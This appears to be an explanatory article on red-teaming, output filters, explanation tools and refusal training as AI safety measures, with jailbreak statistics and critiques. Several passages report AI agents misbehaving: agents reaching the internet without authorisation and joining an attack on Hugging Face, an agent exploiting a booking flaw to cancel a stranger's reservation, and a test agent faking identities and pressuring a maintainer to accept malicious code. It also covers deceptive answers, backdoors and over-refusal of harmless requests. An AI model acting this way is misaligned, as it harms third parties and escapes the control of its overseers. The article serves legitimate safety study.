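# Red-teaming, output filters and explanation tools as after-the-fact AI safety measures: what each catches and what each misses

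## What are after-the-fact safety measures?

After-the-fact safety measures are checks on an AI model that already exists. They act on the model's behaviour, answers or reasoning without changing the process that made it. The best-known are red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a model to find out where it fails; output filters, which block harmful answers; and explanation tools, which are meant to show why a model did what it did. Critics call all three reactive because they act only after the model has its faults. The alternative is an upstream control, such as removing dangerous material from the training text or limiting what a system has permission to do. How far the criticism holds depends a good deal on what "after" means, which is easier to see from how developers build language models. These are programs, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that learn from very large amounts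 of text to produce text of their own.

### From training data to daily use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into six stages, which overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean the training data, a huge set of examples from across the internet. During the next stage, pretraining, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, and when it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns an input into an output. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting "base model" has broad abilities but, according to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, no built-in safety protocols.

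In post-training, developers show the model worked examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and use reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that human raters or another AI system prefer. They alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification. Red-teaming usually happens during this stage, on a model that is finished or nearly finished. Developers then combine the model with other components to make a product. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface and web access. An output filter is one of these added components, and it is used mainly after release. Developers also monitor and update the released system, so faults found in use can inform the next version. Explanation tools can be used at any stage where there is a model and a decision to explain.

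The attackers in red-teaming may be employees, outside specialists, members of the public working for a bounty, or other AI models. They often look for a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, in which tests of dangerous capabilities show whether a model needs safeguards and red-teaming shows whether those safeguards are enough. Because a real attacker may put in far more effort than a test team, the strategy would give the team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards.

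An output filter is a separate check on the model's answer, often with the user's request as additional input. It is usually a classifier, a model trained to sort items into categories, in this case harmful and harmless. If the classifier rates an answer as too likely to be harmful, the system withholds it or stops it partway.

Explanation tools are more varied. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a decision that a separate method produces afterwards. One common kind, feature attribution, scores how much each part of the input contributed to the decision. For a rejected loan application, it might put most of the weight on the applicant's income. Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a person or another program can monitor this chain of thought. Researchers can also train an activation probe, a small classifier that works on a model's internal numerical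 states instead of its text. Methods for interpreting those internal states are the least established in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found, on evidence up to December 2025, that production systems had made little use of them.

### After what?

Suppose a language model has learned from its training text the false claim that two particular medicines are safe to take together. The fault exists from the day training ends. The behaviour occurs when somebody asks about the medicines and the model gives the wrong answer, and the harm occurs when that person takes them together. The behaviour may come months after the fault, and the harm a few minutes after the behaviour. A safety measure can come between the fault and the behaviour, between the behaviour and the harm, or after the harm.

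Red-teaming takes place after a model has developed a fault, but if the developer does it before release, the public has not yet encountered the resulting behaviour. For example, a pharmacist on the red team might ask a question in March that exposes a bad answer. If the developer acts on the finding, this can prevent users from getting that answer in June.

A filter acts after the model has generated text, but often before the user sees it. The Frontier Model Forum describes some systems that block a response before it reaches the user and others that vet it during generation. With the second kind, a user may have read the first half of an answer by the time the filter stops the rest. An AI agent, a system that takes actions such as running code or sending messages, may do harm as soon as it acts. A check can prevent that harm only if the system holds the action back until the check has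 finished.

An explanation comes after a model's decision, but it can still come before any harm if people wait for it. A doctor may study an attribution before acting on a model's diagnosis, or an investigator may study the same attribution after a patient has fallen ill. Chain-of-thought monitoring is harder to classify as after-the-fact, because the reasoning precedes the answer and a monitor can in principle warn of a behaviour before it happens.

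All three measures are therefore reactive with respect to the fault, almost by definition. None of them by itself removes the false claim about the medicines from the model. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object to reactivity in this sense in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, where they criticize treating human concerns as patches that developers apply downstream. It does not follow that the measures come too late to prevent harm, and a critic who thinks they do has to argue it separately for each one.

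### Refusal training

Refusal training falls between after-the-fact measures and upstream controls. During post-training, developers teach the model to decline harmful requests. This changes the weights, so it is part of producing the model, but red teams often supply the training material. In adversarial training, developers construct attacks that make the model misbehave and then train it to handle them properly. Nearly all state-of-the-art models now undergo adversarial training.

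OpenAI has automated much of the loop of finding failures and training against them. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an attacking model that trains against a varied population of defending models while they train against it. The attacker is rewarded for each valid failure it provokes, and the defenders are rewarded for resisting the attack and finishing their original task, so each side gets harder practice as the other improves. OpenAI has used progressively stronger attackers of this kind in training every production model since GPT-5.2. Such an attacker finds failures after the fact in the model it attacks, but its findings can help prevent them in the next model.

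Gains from after-the-fact measures can be large. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests for cyberattack help in the company's own jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still did not refuse about one request in twelve. In Astra's system card, a published account of its safety testing, OpenAI describes retesting the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and training it to refuse more when the company has flagged a user as high risk.

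A more basic limit of refusal training is that it changes how the model responds without removing the underlying capability. According to the Frontier Model Forum, later fine-tuning on a few dozen harmful examples is sometimes enough to undo it. Refusal training can also make the model decline harmless requests, such as legitimate medical questions. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes this to cues in the harmful training examples that the model learns to associate with refusal, even when they appear in harmless requests. In its experiments, 248 harmless examples built around those cues gave a better balance of safety and usefulness than about 22,000 generic ones. OpenAI has moved away from flat refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares its o3 model, which had refusal training, with GPT-5 Thinking, which had "safe-completion" training. The newer method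 is based on whether the answer itself is safe, which leaves room for partial help.

### Open and closed models

Which safety measures stay in place depends on who runs the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on machines it controls, and users reach the model through an app or API. The developer can therefore run every request through its filter, close accounts, and replace the model for everyone at once.

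An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. An output filter is a separate program, so anyone running a copy of the model can leave it out. Refusal training is built into the weights, but a motivated user can remove it by fine-tuning. Red-teaming before release is as useful as it is for a closed model, and perhaps more necessary, because the developer cannot recall the weights or make anyone install a corrected version. Open weights partly compensate for these problems by letting many more outsiders test a model and examine its internal states. The problems affect strong models as well as weak ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones.

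### Counting the errors

Tests of these measures report several different rates, which are easy to confuse. In an invented example, a chatbot receives 1,000 requests, of which 50 seek harmful help and 950 are harmless. The model answers all of them, and a filter checks each request together with its answer.

| | Filter blocks | Filter lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 45 | 5 | 50 |
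| Harmless | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

The miss rate is the share of harmful items that a check lets through, here 5 of 50, or 10%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, here 19 of 950, or 2%. Because harmless requests are far more common, even this low rate means that 19 of the 64 blocked requests, about 30%, were harmless. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because a filter that blocked nothing would have been right in 95% of cases, close to this filter's 97.6%.

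Many classifiers produce a score, and the developer chooses the score at which the system blocks an answer. A lower threshold catches more harmful answers but also blocks more harmless ones, so a miss rate means little without the false positive rate. Refusal training can produce the same two errors, and researchers test for each separately. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a paper on code-writing models, lists HarmBench for compliance with harmful requests and XSTest for refusals of harmless ones.

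The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain the forbidden behaviour. If all 50 harmful requests in the table are attacks, the rate is 5 in 50, or 10%. This equals the miss rate only because the imaginary model never refuses. In a real system, an attack has to get past the model's refusals as well as the filter. What counts as an attempt also varies. Wallace and colleagues count a test case as a success if at least one attack on it works, and in a chart of developers' own figures in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attackers get ten attempts. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The same model could therefore be described by either 10% or 65%, although real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from their failures.

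### Misuse, accident and misalignment

Measuring any of these rates requires someone to judge which outputs are harmful, which is harder for some harms than for others. In misuse, a person deliberately uses the system to cause harm, and the system may be working exactly as designed, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out. In an accident, the model makes an error. Shah and colleagues, who call these cases mistakes, give the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it lacks the information that the line needs maintenance. In misalignment, the model pursues something its developers did not intend. Shah and colleagues give the example of a system whose confident answers stand up to human scrutiny even though the system has information showing they are wrong.

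The distinction between accident and misalignment is not sharp. Shah and colleagues base it on whether the system "knowingly" causes harm, and they use the word broadly enough to include an instinctive bias left over from training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts unreliability and loss of control in the same top-level category, malfunctions, and treats malicious use separately. Separating the problems is still useful, because progress on one can worsen another. Some people have bad goals, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning a model with human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

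The three measures also cover different risks. Filters suit misuse best, since a developer can specify forbidden subjects in advance. The false claim about the two medicines would probably pass, because the subject is permitted and the wrong answer looks much like a right one. An answer that deceives expert overseers would presumably get past a filter as well. Red-teaming also suits misuse best, because the tester plays a hostile user. It finds accidents if somebody thinks to test ordinary use, and misalignment if the model behaves the same under test as it does elsewhere, which is not a safe assumption. Explanation tools add little against misuse, because the request usually explains the output. They would be most useful against misalignment, where the answer can look fine and the problem is how the model arrived at it.

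## Why do critics say these measures cannot be relied on?

Critics who call red-teaming, output filters and explanation tools reactive often compare them to inspection at the end of a production line. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Inspection finds faults, but it does not stop them arising.
2. Tests cover a tiny part of the ways in which people will use a system.
3. The capacity to inspect does not grow as fast as deployment.
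4. Inspectors cannot see the process that produces the faults.
5. Therefore, developers must build safety in at an earlier stage.

All five steps appear in *You Cannot Inspect Safety Into a System* (2026), an essay on the EU's Futurium site. Its author has a stake in the argument because the author's team is developing a rival technique called ATLAS, and the essay gives no test results for it. The essay is therefore weak evidence on its own. But researchers with no stake in ATLAS have defended most of the same premises, so they are worth testing one at a time.

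### Deming and the production line

The comparison comes from W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who taught quality control to Japanese executives in 1950. He later published a 14-point summary of his teaching in *Out of the Crisis* (1986), according to UTA Pressbooks' *Deming's 14 Points*. The third point, as the Deming Institute gives it, begins "Cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality" and goes on to recommend building quality into the product so that mass inspection is unnecessary. The Futurium essay argues that a company relying on inspection has already accepted that it will make defective goods, and that the only question left is how many will get past the inspectors.

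Deming still wanted manufacturers to measure their parts. Iowa State University's *Deming's 14 Points* describes the alternative to mass inspection as process control through statistical techniques. For example, workers might measure a few parts from each batch, notice that the holes are getting wider, and adjust the drill before it produces scrap. An inspector could take the same measurements but would use them to reject bad parts, while workers practicing process control use them to change how they make the next ones. Much of what AI developers do with red-team results is closer to process control, which complicates the comparison with mass inspection.

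### Do checks only find faults?

A red-team report does not fix the problems it describes. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that red-teaming is a performance unless an organisation has a process for fixing what it finds and checking that the fixes cause no new problems. They also say that red-teaming, which grew out of Prussian war games in the early 19th century, was originally meant to challenge a plan's assumptions in advance. They think AI companies miss the point by mostly testing what they have already built.

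Majumdar and colleagues propose red-teaming earlier and more widely, at seven stages from a system's inception to its retirement. At inception, a red team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all and what the system must never do. At the data stage, it would look for groups of people who are underrepresented in the training examples, and for ways an attacker could plant harmful examples. They do not test this proposal, and they acknowledge that methods from cybersecurity may not carry over to AI.

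Red-team findings do change later training, as even researchers who think testing is inadequate accept. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that a developer can correct the unsafe behaviour that red-teamers find, or halt training or deployment. OpenAI makes such corrections on a large scale by training its models against an automated attacker. The critics' premise is therefore right about one model at the moment of inspection, but wrong about a series of models in which each benefits from the failures of the last. The critics still have a point about undiscovered faults, because developers can correct a failure only after somebody has found it.

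Filters leave the underlying fault in place, so they need a different defence. A filter that blocks a harmful answer before anyone reads it still prevents the harm. Control engineers have long used "safety filters" in this sense. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) describes such a filter as having three parts. A monitor scores each proposed action, a fallback policy supplies a safer one, and an intervention rule chooses between them. The proposed action goes ahead if its score is above zero, and otherwise the fallback replaces it.

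By this standard, most guardrails for language models are incomplete, because they have a monitor but no policy for what to do when it detects a problem. This may not matter much for a chatbot, where withholding the answer is often enough, but it matters more for a system in the middle of a physical task. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which would become dangerous if someone switched off its controller while it was moving.

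Monitoring also reduces risk only if its warnings lead to timely intervention. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) classes it mainly as a way to detect and escalate problems. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe a failure to intervene in time. In late May 2026, an OpenAI team noticed that some AI agents in a cybersecurity test were communicating and reaching the internet without authorisation. The team did not recognise how serious this was, and the tests continued. In July, about 700 agents took part in a real attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's broader investigation began only on July 19, after its security monitoring raised the alarm.

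A check made after an AI agent acts can come too late to undo the harm. An Australian user asked a personal AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waitlist for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and tested this by removing the first person on the waitlist. The user immediately asked it to reverse the cancellation, but it could not. Only checking the cancellation before the agent made it could have prevented this.

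### How much does a small sample prove?

The Futurium essay points out that every passenger on an aircraft flies in the same airframe, while each user of an AI system writes different prompts, often in settings that the developers never tried. Developers therefore test only a tiny fraction of the inputs that the system will receive. Whether this is a problem depends on how closely the tested inputs resemble the rest. A poll of 1,000 voters can give a good estimate of opinion in a country of 50 million if the pollster picks them at random.

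Dalrymple and colleagues accept this for ordinary use. If an autonomous car drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, they think it is reasonable to conclude that the car will probably fail less than once per million miles under the same conditions. But they worry that conditions change. For instance, human drivers may drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used to them, and then the earlier figure no longer applies.

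The assumption fails altogether for jailbreaks, because attackers search for inputs that the tests missed. Dalrymple and colleagues note that users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its public release, despite several months of detailed evaluation. In an extreme case, somebody could give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a secret trigger sets off, and use cryptography to make it very hard to detect without the trigger, even with more tests of the same kind.

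The premise is therefore much stronger for misuse than for common accidents, which a reasonably representative test should find. This is a problem for red-teaming, because misuse is the risk it suits best. Red-teamers can prove that a weakness exists by exploiting it, but their failure to find one is poor evidence that there is none.

### Can inspection keep up?

The Futurium essay contrasts aircraft, which take about a decade to go from a finished design to commercial service, with AI systems, which go from an internal training run to hundreds of millions of users within months. It argues that companies always assume their capacity to inspect will grow with deployment, and that it never does. Its main example is social media, where the number of posts has grown much faster than the capacity to moderate them.

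The word "never" seems too strong for software. A developer can filter every answer at a cost roughly proportional to use, and automated attackers now do some of the red-teaming. Replacing a closed model for all its users is also far quicker than recalling a car.

Human judgement is harder to scale. People still have to decide which outputs count as harmful, which warnings matter and which failures to fix first. The agents in the OpenAI incident exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, far more than a few people could read closely while the tests were running. Software development has a similar problem. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a plan for a British government research programme, that AI agents can now produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, but the ability to verify it has lagged behind. She proposes having AI systems help by producing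 mathematical proofs that a small, trusted program can verify. If that works, the remaining bottleneck will be the people who must decide what the systems should prove.

### Does the inspector need to see the cause?

Even the people who built a model largely cannot read the internal state that leads it to a bad answer, according to the Futurium essay. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes a narrower version of this point about the kind of classifier used in filters. Such a classifier learns a boundary around the failures in its training examples but not what happened inside the model to produce them, so it may miss the same kind of failure when an attack takes a different form.

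But people can stop a mistake without understanding it. A pharmacist can reject a prescription for a dangerous dose without knowing why the doctor wrote it. Not knowing the cause is a bigger problem when trying to fix the fault. If a developer trains a model to stop giving 50 bad answers and it stops, the training may have removed the fault that caused them, or only those 50 answers.

Better access to the model's internals may not solve this. Park and colleagues studied harm that arises from the combination of images and text in two models that process both. In LlavaGuard, a model built for safety classification, deleting 5% of a selected set of internal features reduced the measured signal of such harm from 87.3% to zero. However, a related method of editing the features spared harmless inputs only within a narrow range, and the model's actual outputs improved only modestly. In Qwen3.5,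 a general-purpose model, a probe sorted inputs into harmless, openly harmful and implicitly harmful with about 88% accuracy. Yet none of the edits Park and colleagues tried reliably suppressed the harmful signal without disturbing harmless inputs.

Results from two models are not conclusive, but they are a problem for ATLAS, the essay's own solution. ATLAS is supposed to detect drift in a model's internal state and correct it before it affects the answer, which requires control as well as detection. Part of ATLAS works during training, but the real-time correction acts on a finished model, so that part is another after-the-fact measure, though it changes the model's internal state rather than its text.

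### The case for acting earlier

Even if all four premises were true, they would show only that inspection is insufficient. The conclusion that developers should build safety in earlier also depends on earlier measures working better. The Futurium essay uses the Boeing 737 MAX as its example. Boeing moved the engines forward, which changed how the aircraft handled, and then tried to compensate with a software system called MCAS and extra material for pilots. Crashes of the aircraft killed 346 people. A reader who replied to the essay in April 2026 pointed out that aviation is also a counterexample, because the industry has made many extremely safe aircraft by combining careful design with redundancy and certification.

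Safety engineers have a more general reason for preferring early measures, based on the hierarchy of controls, a standard ranking of ways to protect people at work. The best option is to eliminate the hazard, followed by substituting something less dangerous, engineering controls such as a guard on a saw, administrative controls such as training and warning signs, and finally protective equipment. The higher measures are generally more reliable because they depend less on people behaving correctly every time. A quieter machine, for example, protects everyone in the room, including workers who wouldn't wear earplugs properly.

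*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers should argue that their systems are safe, applies a similar order to advanced AI. Developers should first try to eliminate a hazard. If they cannot, they should reduce the risk by changing the design, restricting who can use the model or adding guardrails. According to the paper, some hazards will remain, just as a nuclear plant always has some risk of a radiological spill.

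The hierarchy gives critics less support than it appears to. An output filter is most like the guard on the saw, which sits in the middle of the ranking, and a guard is worth keeping even if a safer saw would be better. Hazards are also harder to eliminate in AI than in many workplaces. A factory may be able to replace a toxic solvent with a harmless one that cleans just as well. But the knowledge of chemistry that makes a language model dangerous in some hands also makes it useful to a chemistry student, so removing that knowledge could make the model useless to the student.

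The case for acting early is stronger for AI agents, because a developer can restrict what an agent does without changing what it knows. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (Cao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a design from engineers at Snap in which a file lists an agent's permitted tools before it runs. In its example, an agent that reviews code changes on the code-hosting site GitHub may read a proposed change and post a comment, but do nothing else. The design aims to rule out unsafe actions in advance instead of filtering them out afterwards. This works only if the list is right and the surrounding software enforces it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face first escaped through a flaw in a package-installation service that they had permission to use.

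### Proof instead of testing

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a more ambitious alternative, which they call "guaranteed safe AI". It has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability of harm. For a system that handles orders for synthetic DNA, the world model would describe how molecular structures relate to disease, and the specification would require the system to reject sequences that could help someone make a pathogen. The verifier would check that the risk from each sequence stayed below a set limit.

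Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridge-building. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but once engineers had a better theory, the failure rate fell to less than 0.4% per decade. Bridge engineers had to model loads and materials, whereas a world model for a general-purpose chatbot might have to include how millions of people will respond to it. A proof can also be valid and still give false assurance if the world model leaves out a route to harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that accurate world models, precise specifications and large-scale verification are all difficult.

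Their design also includes a check on outputs, in which the verifier must approve each one before it can affect the world. The verifier therefore occupies much the same position as an output filter, but it gives stronger assurance than an ordinary filter, which gives only a statistical judgement. They therefore object to current methods mostly because the evidence is weak, and much less because the check comes late. They recommend continuing with red-teaming and other cheap methods while research on stronger ones proceeds.

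The proposal's backers have adjusted their plans since 2024. Dalrymple led a programme based on it at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that he had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised machine-learning systems because general AI models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann, another co-author, took over as programme director. In May 2026 she wrote that £18 million had moved from that work to mathematical tools, and that timely international agreement on using verified "gatekeepers" for powerful AI had become less likely. The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity, where it can verify particular pieces of software.

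Yoshua Bengio, also a co-author, now advocates combining early and late measures. He and Lu propose a supervisory model, Scientist AI, which would predict the consequences of an agent's proposed actions. They would not reward it in training for the effects of its predictions, to remove any incentive to manipulate people. They would combine it with independent verification, monitoring while the agent runs, and limits on the agent's permissions.

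### Harm that depends on context

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think both sides of this debate expect too much of the model. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), from their newsletter AI Snake Oil, they argue that whether an output is harmful usually depends on facts the model does not have. Their main example is a phishing email, which tricks the recipient into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the attacker never has to show the model, so the only sure way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing any emails.

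They make the same argument about disinformation and biology. A propagandist can ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context later. Somebody trying to make a biological weapon would mostly need help with general laboratory work, so the only way to ensure that a model never helped would be to make it refuse all bioengineering questions. The biology example depends partly on their judgement that the dangerous information was already easy to find online and that the practical steps were the hard part. They were judging the models of early 2024, and that judgement becomes less secure as models get better at helping with the practical steps.

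If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, output filters have a serious problem, because a filter that reads only the request and the answer has no more context than the model does. Building safety in earlier does not help either, because a model that can write a good business email can write a good phishing email, however carefully the developer chose its training data. They conclude that defences against misuse should be mainly outside the model, at the point where an attacker tries to use its output. For phishing, this means email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, which work whether a person or a machine wrote the message. They admit that such defences place a large burden on the rest of society.

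These critics would keep red-teaming but change its purpose. They see little value in asking whether a particular model can be misused, because any model can be. They want red teams to find out what new things attackers can do with the best models, so that others have time to prepare. They also want third parties to lead this work, because a developer that discovers a serious misuse it cannot prevent would have to admit to releasing the model anyway.

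Narayanan and Kapoor say the argument applies mainly to misuse and less strongly to accidents. They also allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used and which a model should always refuse to produce. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that general rules against either are unhelpful. The disagreement is fairly small, since Narayanan and Kapoor also say that training models to refuse is sometimes worthwhile.

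A bigger problem with their argument is that the amount of missing context varies. A company that hosts a closed model can examine hundreds of requests from the same account, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think this makes it much easier to identify malicious users than judging each request alone. AI agents leave even more evidence. Lu and Bengio describe a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent submitted malicious code to a real public software project, invented online identities to support the change, and pressed the project's maintainer to accept it. A monitor with access to the agent's whole record would have had most of the necessary context. The argument is strongest when an attacker divides a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces and gives the model only one of them.

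## What does red-teaming find?

Missing context is a problem for red-teamers from the start, because they have to decide what counts as a harmful answer before they attack anything. A port scanner, a program that finds open entry points on a computer network, can help a security team close them or a criminal get in. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) uses this example to explain how Scale AI tests models for help with cyberattacks. Scale sells red-teaming to AI developers, businesses and public bodies, so it has a reason to make the work look necessary. But it describes its procedure in enough detail for readers to judge it, and other testers follow much the same steps.

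### The steps of an exercise

A red team first chooses a harm and an attacker. Scale's cyber exercises cover eight kinds of attacker capability, from reconnaissance to data theft. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tests cyberattacks and explosives separately because people who build ransomware don't usually build bombs, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Cognitive Revolution's account of an interview with FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave. The team also decides what access the attacker has. A member of the public gets the finished product with every safeguard running, but testers may ask the developer to switch some off to see what the others do alone.

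The team then writes requests that the model should refuse. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a test for risks to national security and public safety, has just over 1,000 of these, all written by experts. It pairs each with a harmless request to catch needless refusals. Scale's cyber team writes four requests on the same topic and checks that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises.

During the attack, red-teamers try these requests on the model and look for ways past its refusals until they succeed or run out of time. Graders then assess the answers. At Scale, they score the request before reading the answer, because a dangerous answer can make an innocent question look malicious. They then score the answer by how much the user would still have to do to cause harm. A user given an explanation still has to write the code and find a target, while one given working code only has to find a target.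 The two scores together determine the severity, so the same working scanner is a medium finding if the user asked to check their own code and a critical one if the user named a target.

Scale grades each conversation as a whole, so three partial answers that add up to a working tool count as a working tool. This catches an attacker who splits up a project, as long as all the pieces are in one conversation.

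The team must then report what it found, which can be difficult. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, complains of inconsistent reporting channels, confidentiality agreements that keep findings from the public, and developers who dispute how serious a finding is. Outside researchers may also break a developer's usage policy just by testing for harmful answers. Gleave has an interest in this issue because FAR.AI tests unreleased models for many developers.

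The last steps are to fix the fault and test again. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how quickly this can happen when the developer cooperates. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, got access to OpenAI's model on October 26, 2026, and delivered its first findings four days later. With the separate biological classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test, and released the model on November 17.

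Versions with the full set of safeguards had always refused these requests, so users of the finished product would probably never have noticed the fault. It would have mattered only if the classifiers failed. SecureBio found it only because OpenAI had provided a version without the classifiers, which outside researchers cannot normally get.

### Who does the attacking?

Two papers from 2022 established methods that developers still use. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez et al.) used one model to write test questions for another and found tens of thousands of offensive replies. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli et al.) collected almost 39,000 attacks from crowdworkers, people hired online for short tasks. It found that models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they got larger, while other types did not.

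Much of the harm found in these early exercises was offensive language, which almost anyone can recognise, so crowdworkers are still suitable for finding it. They are much less suitable for testing whether a model will help with weapons or hacking, because most of them could not tell whether a dangerous-looking answer would work.

A paid bounty also draws on a crowd, but rewards the people who succeed. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, has run 19 public contests since September 2024. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, contestants have held 8.5 million conversations with 147 models and won more than $1 million. That is about 12 cents in prize money per conversation, though staff and computing cost extra. In one set of results on the tracker, only 1,179 of 4,508 contestants ever got a forbidden answer. Together they got 157,308, an average of 133 each. A bounty seems to work largely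 by finding the minority of people who are good at getting forbidden answers.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) directly compared attacks assembled by experts with attacks assembled by a program. They work with FAR.AI, and some of the companies they rank may be its clients. They collected 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly from public sources. These blocks can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. A program assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and experts assembled another 500. In July 2026 the team tried all 1,500 on each of four leading models, using requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber harms. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these five domains.

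| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the experts' attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. Gleave thinks people are better at recognising a pattern that will work in general, whereas an automated search can settle on something that happened to work once.

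But the experts mostly found more of what the program had already found. Timm and colleagues ranked the ten combinations of weak model and domain by how often attacks succeeded, once for the experts and once for the program, and the two rankings were almost the same (correlation 0.93). A developer can therefore spend a few hundred dollars to learn where a model is weak, and may need experts mainly to learn how weak it is.

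The dollar figures are useful for comparing models but are not market prices. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's own announcement, notes that they assume an attacker who already has the organisation's tools. Random assembly is also a crude form of automation. OpenAI's automated attacker learns from its failures, so it should get further than a program that does not use the model's answers.

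### Does every model break?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that it had found universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that work across a range of malicious requests, in every system it had tested. The forbidden information its attacks extracted was about as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would have given. AISI is a government body with no product to sell, although it relies on partnerships with developers for much of this work.

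The safeguards had nevertheless improved. AISI compared two unnamed models, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first, using a publicly known weakness, and the attack worked 98% of the time. The second took more than seven hours and required a new attack, which worked 89% of the time. The widely reported 40-fold increase in effort comes from this comparison. It covers a single pair of models and one of the most heavily defended kinds of harm, so it does not establish a general rate of progress.

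Other comparisons in the same report show uneven progress. On one model, an expert needed five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for another kind of request. Breaking an open-weight model took 20 minutes, compared with five hours for a well-defended closed one. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, and differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Davies, an AISI researcher, explains in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that safety gains come from engineering investment and do not arrive automatically as models get smarter.

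AISI and FAR.AI tested different things, so AISI's finding does not necessarily conflict with FAR.AI's results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's experts could study a model's responses, change their approach and invent new attacks. For FAR.AI, Timm and colleagues tried a fixed set of 1,500 attacks and deliberately left out any that adapt to the target. A model that resists all 1,500 may still fail against experts who can adapt. The models were also different, because AISI published its report seven months before FAR.AI's tests.

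Where FAR.AI found no successful attacks, jailbreaks could still exist, even among the attacks it sampled from. When 1,000 random attempts all fail, the usual statistical rule gives 95% confidence that the true success rate is below about 0.3%. With 100 million possible attacks, that means up to about 300,000 could still work. Timm and colleagues describe their standard as a minimum that cannot guarantee security.

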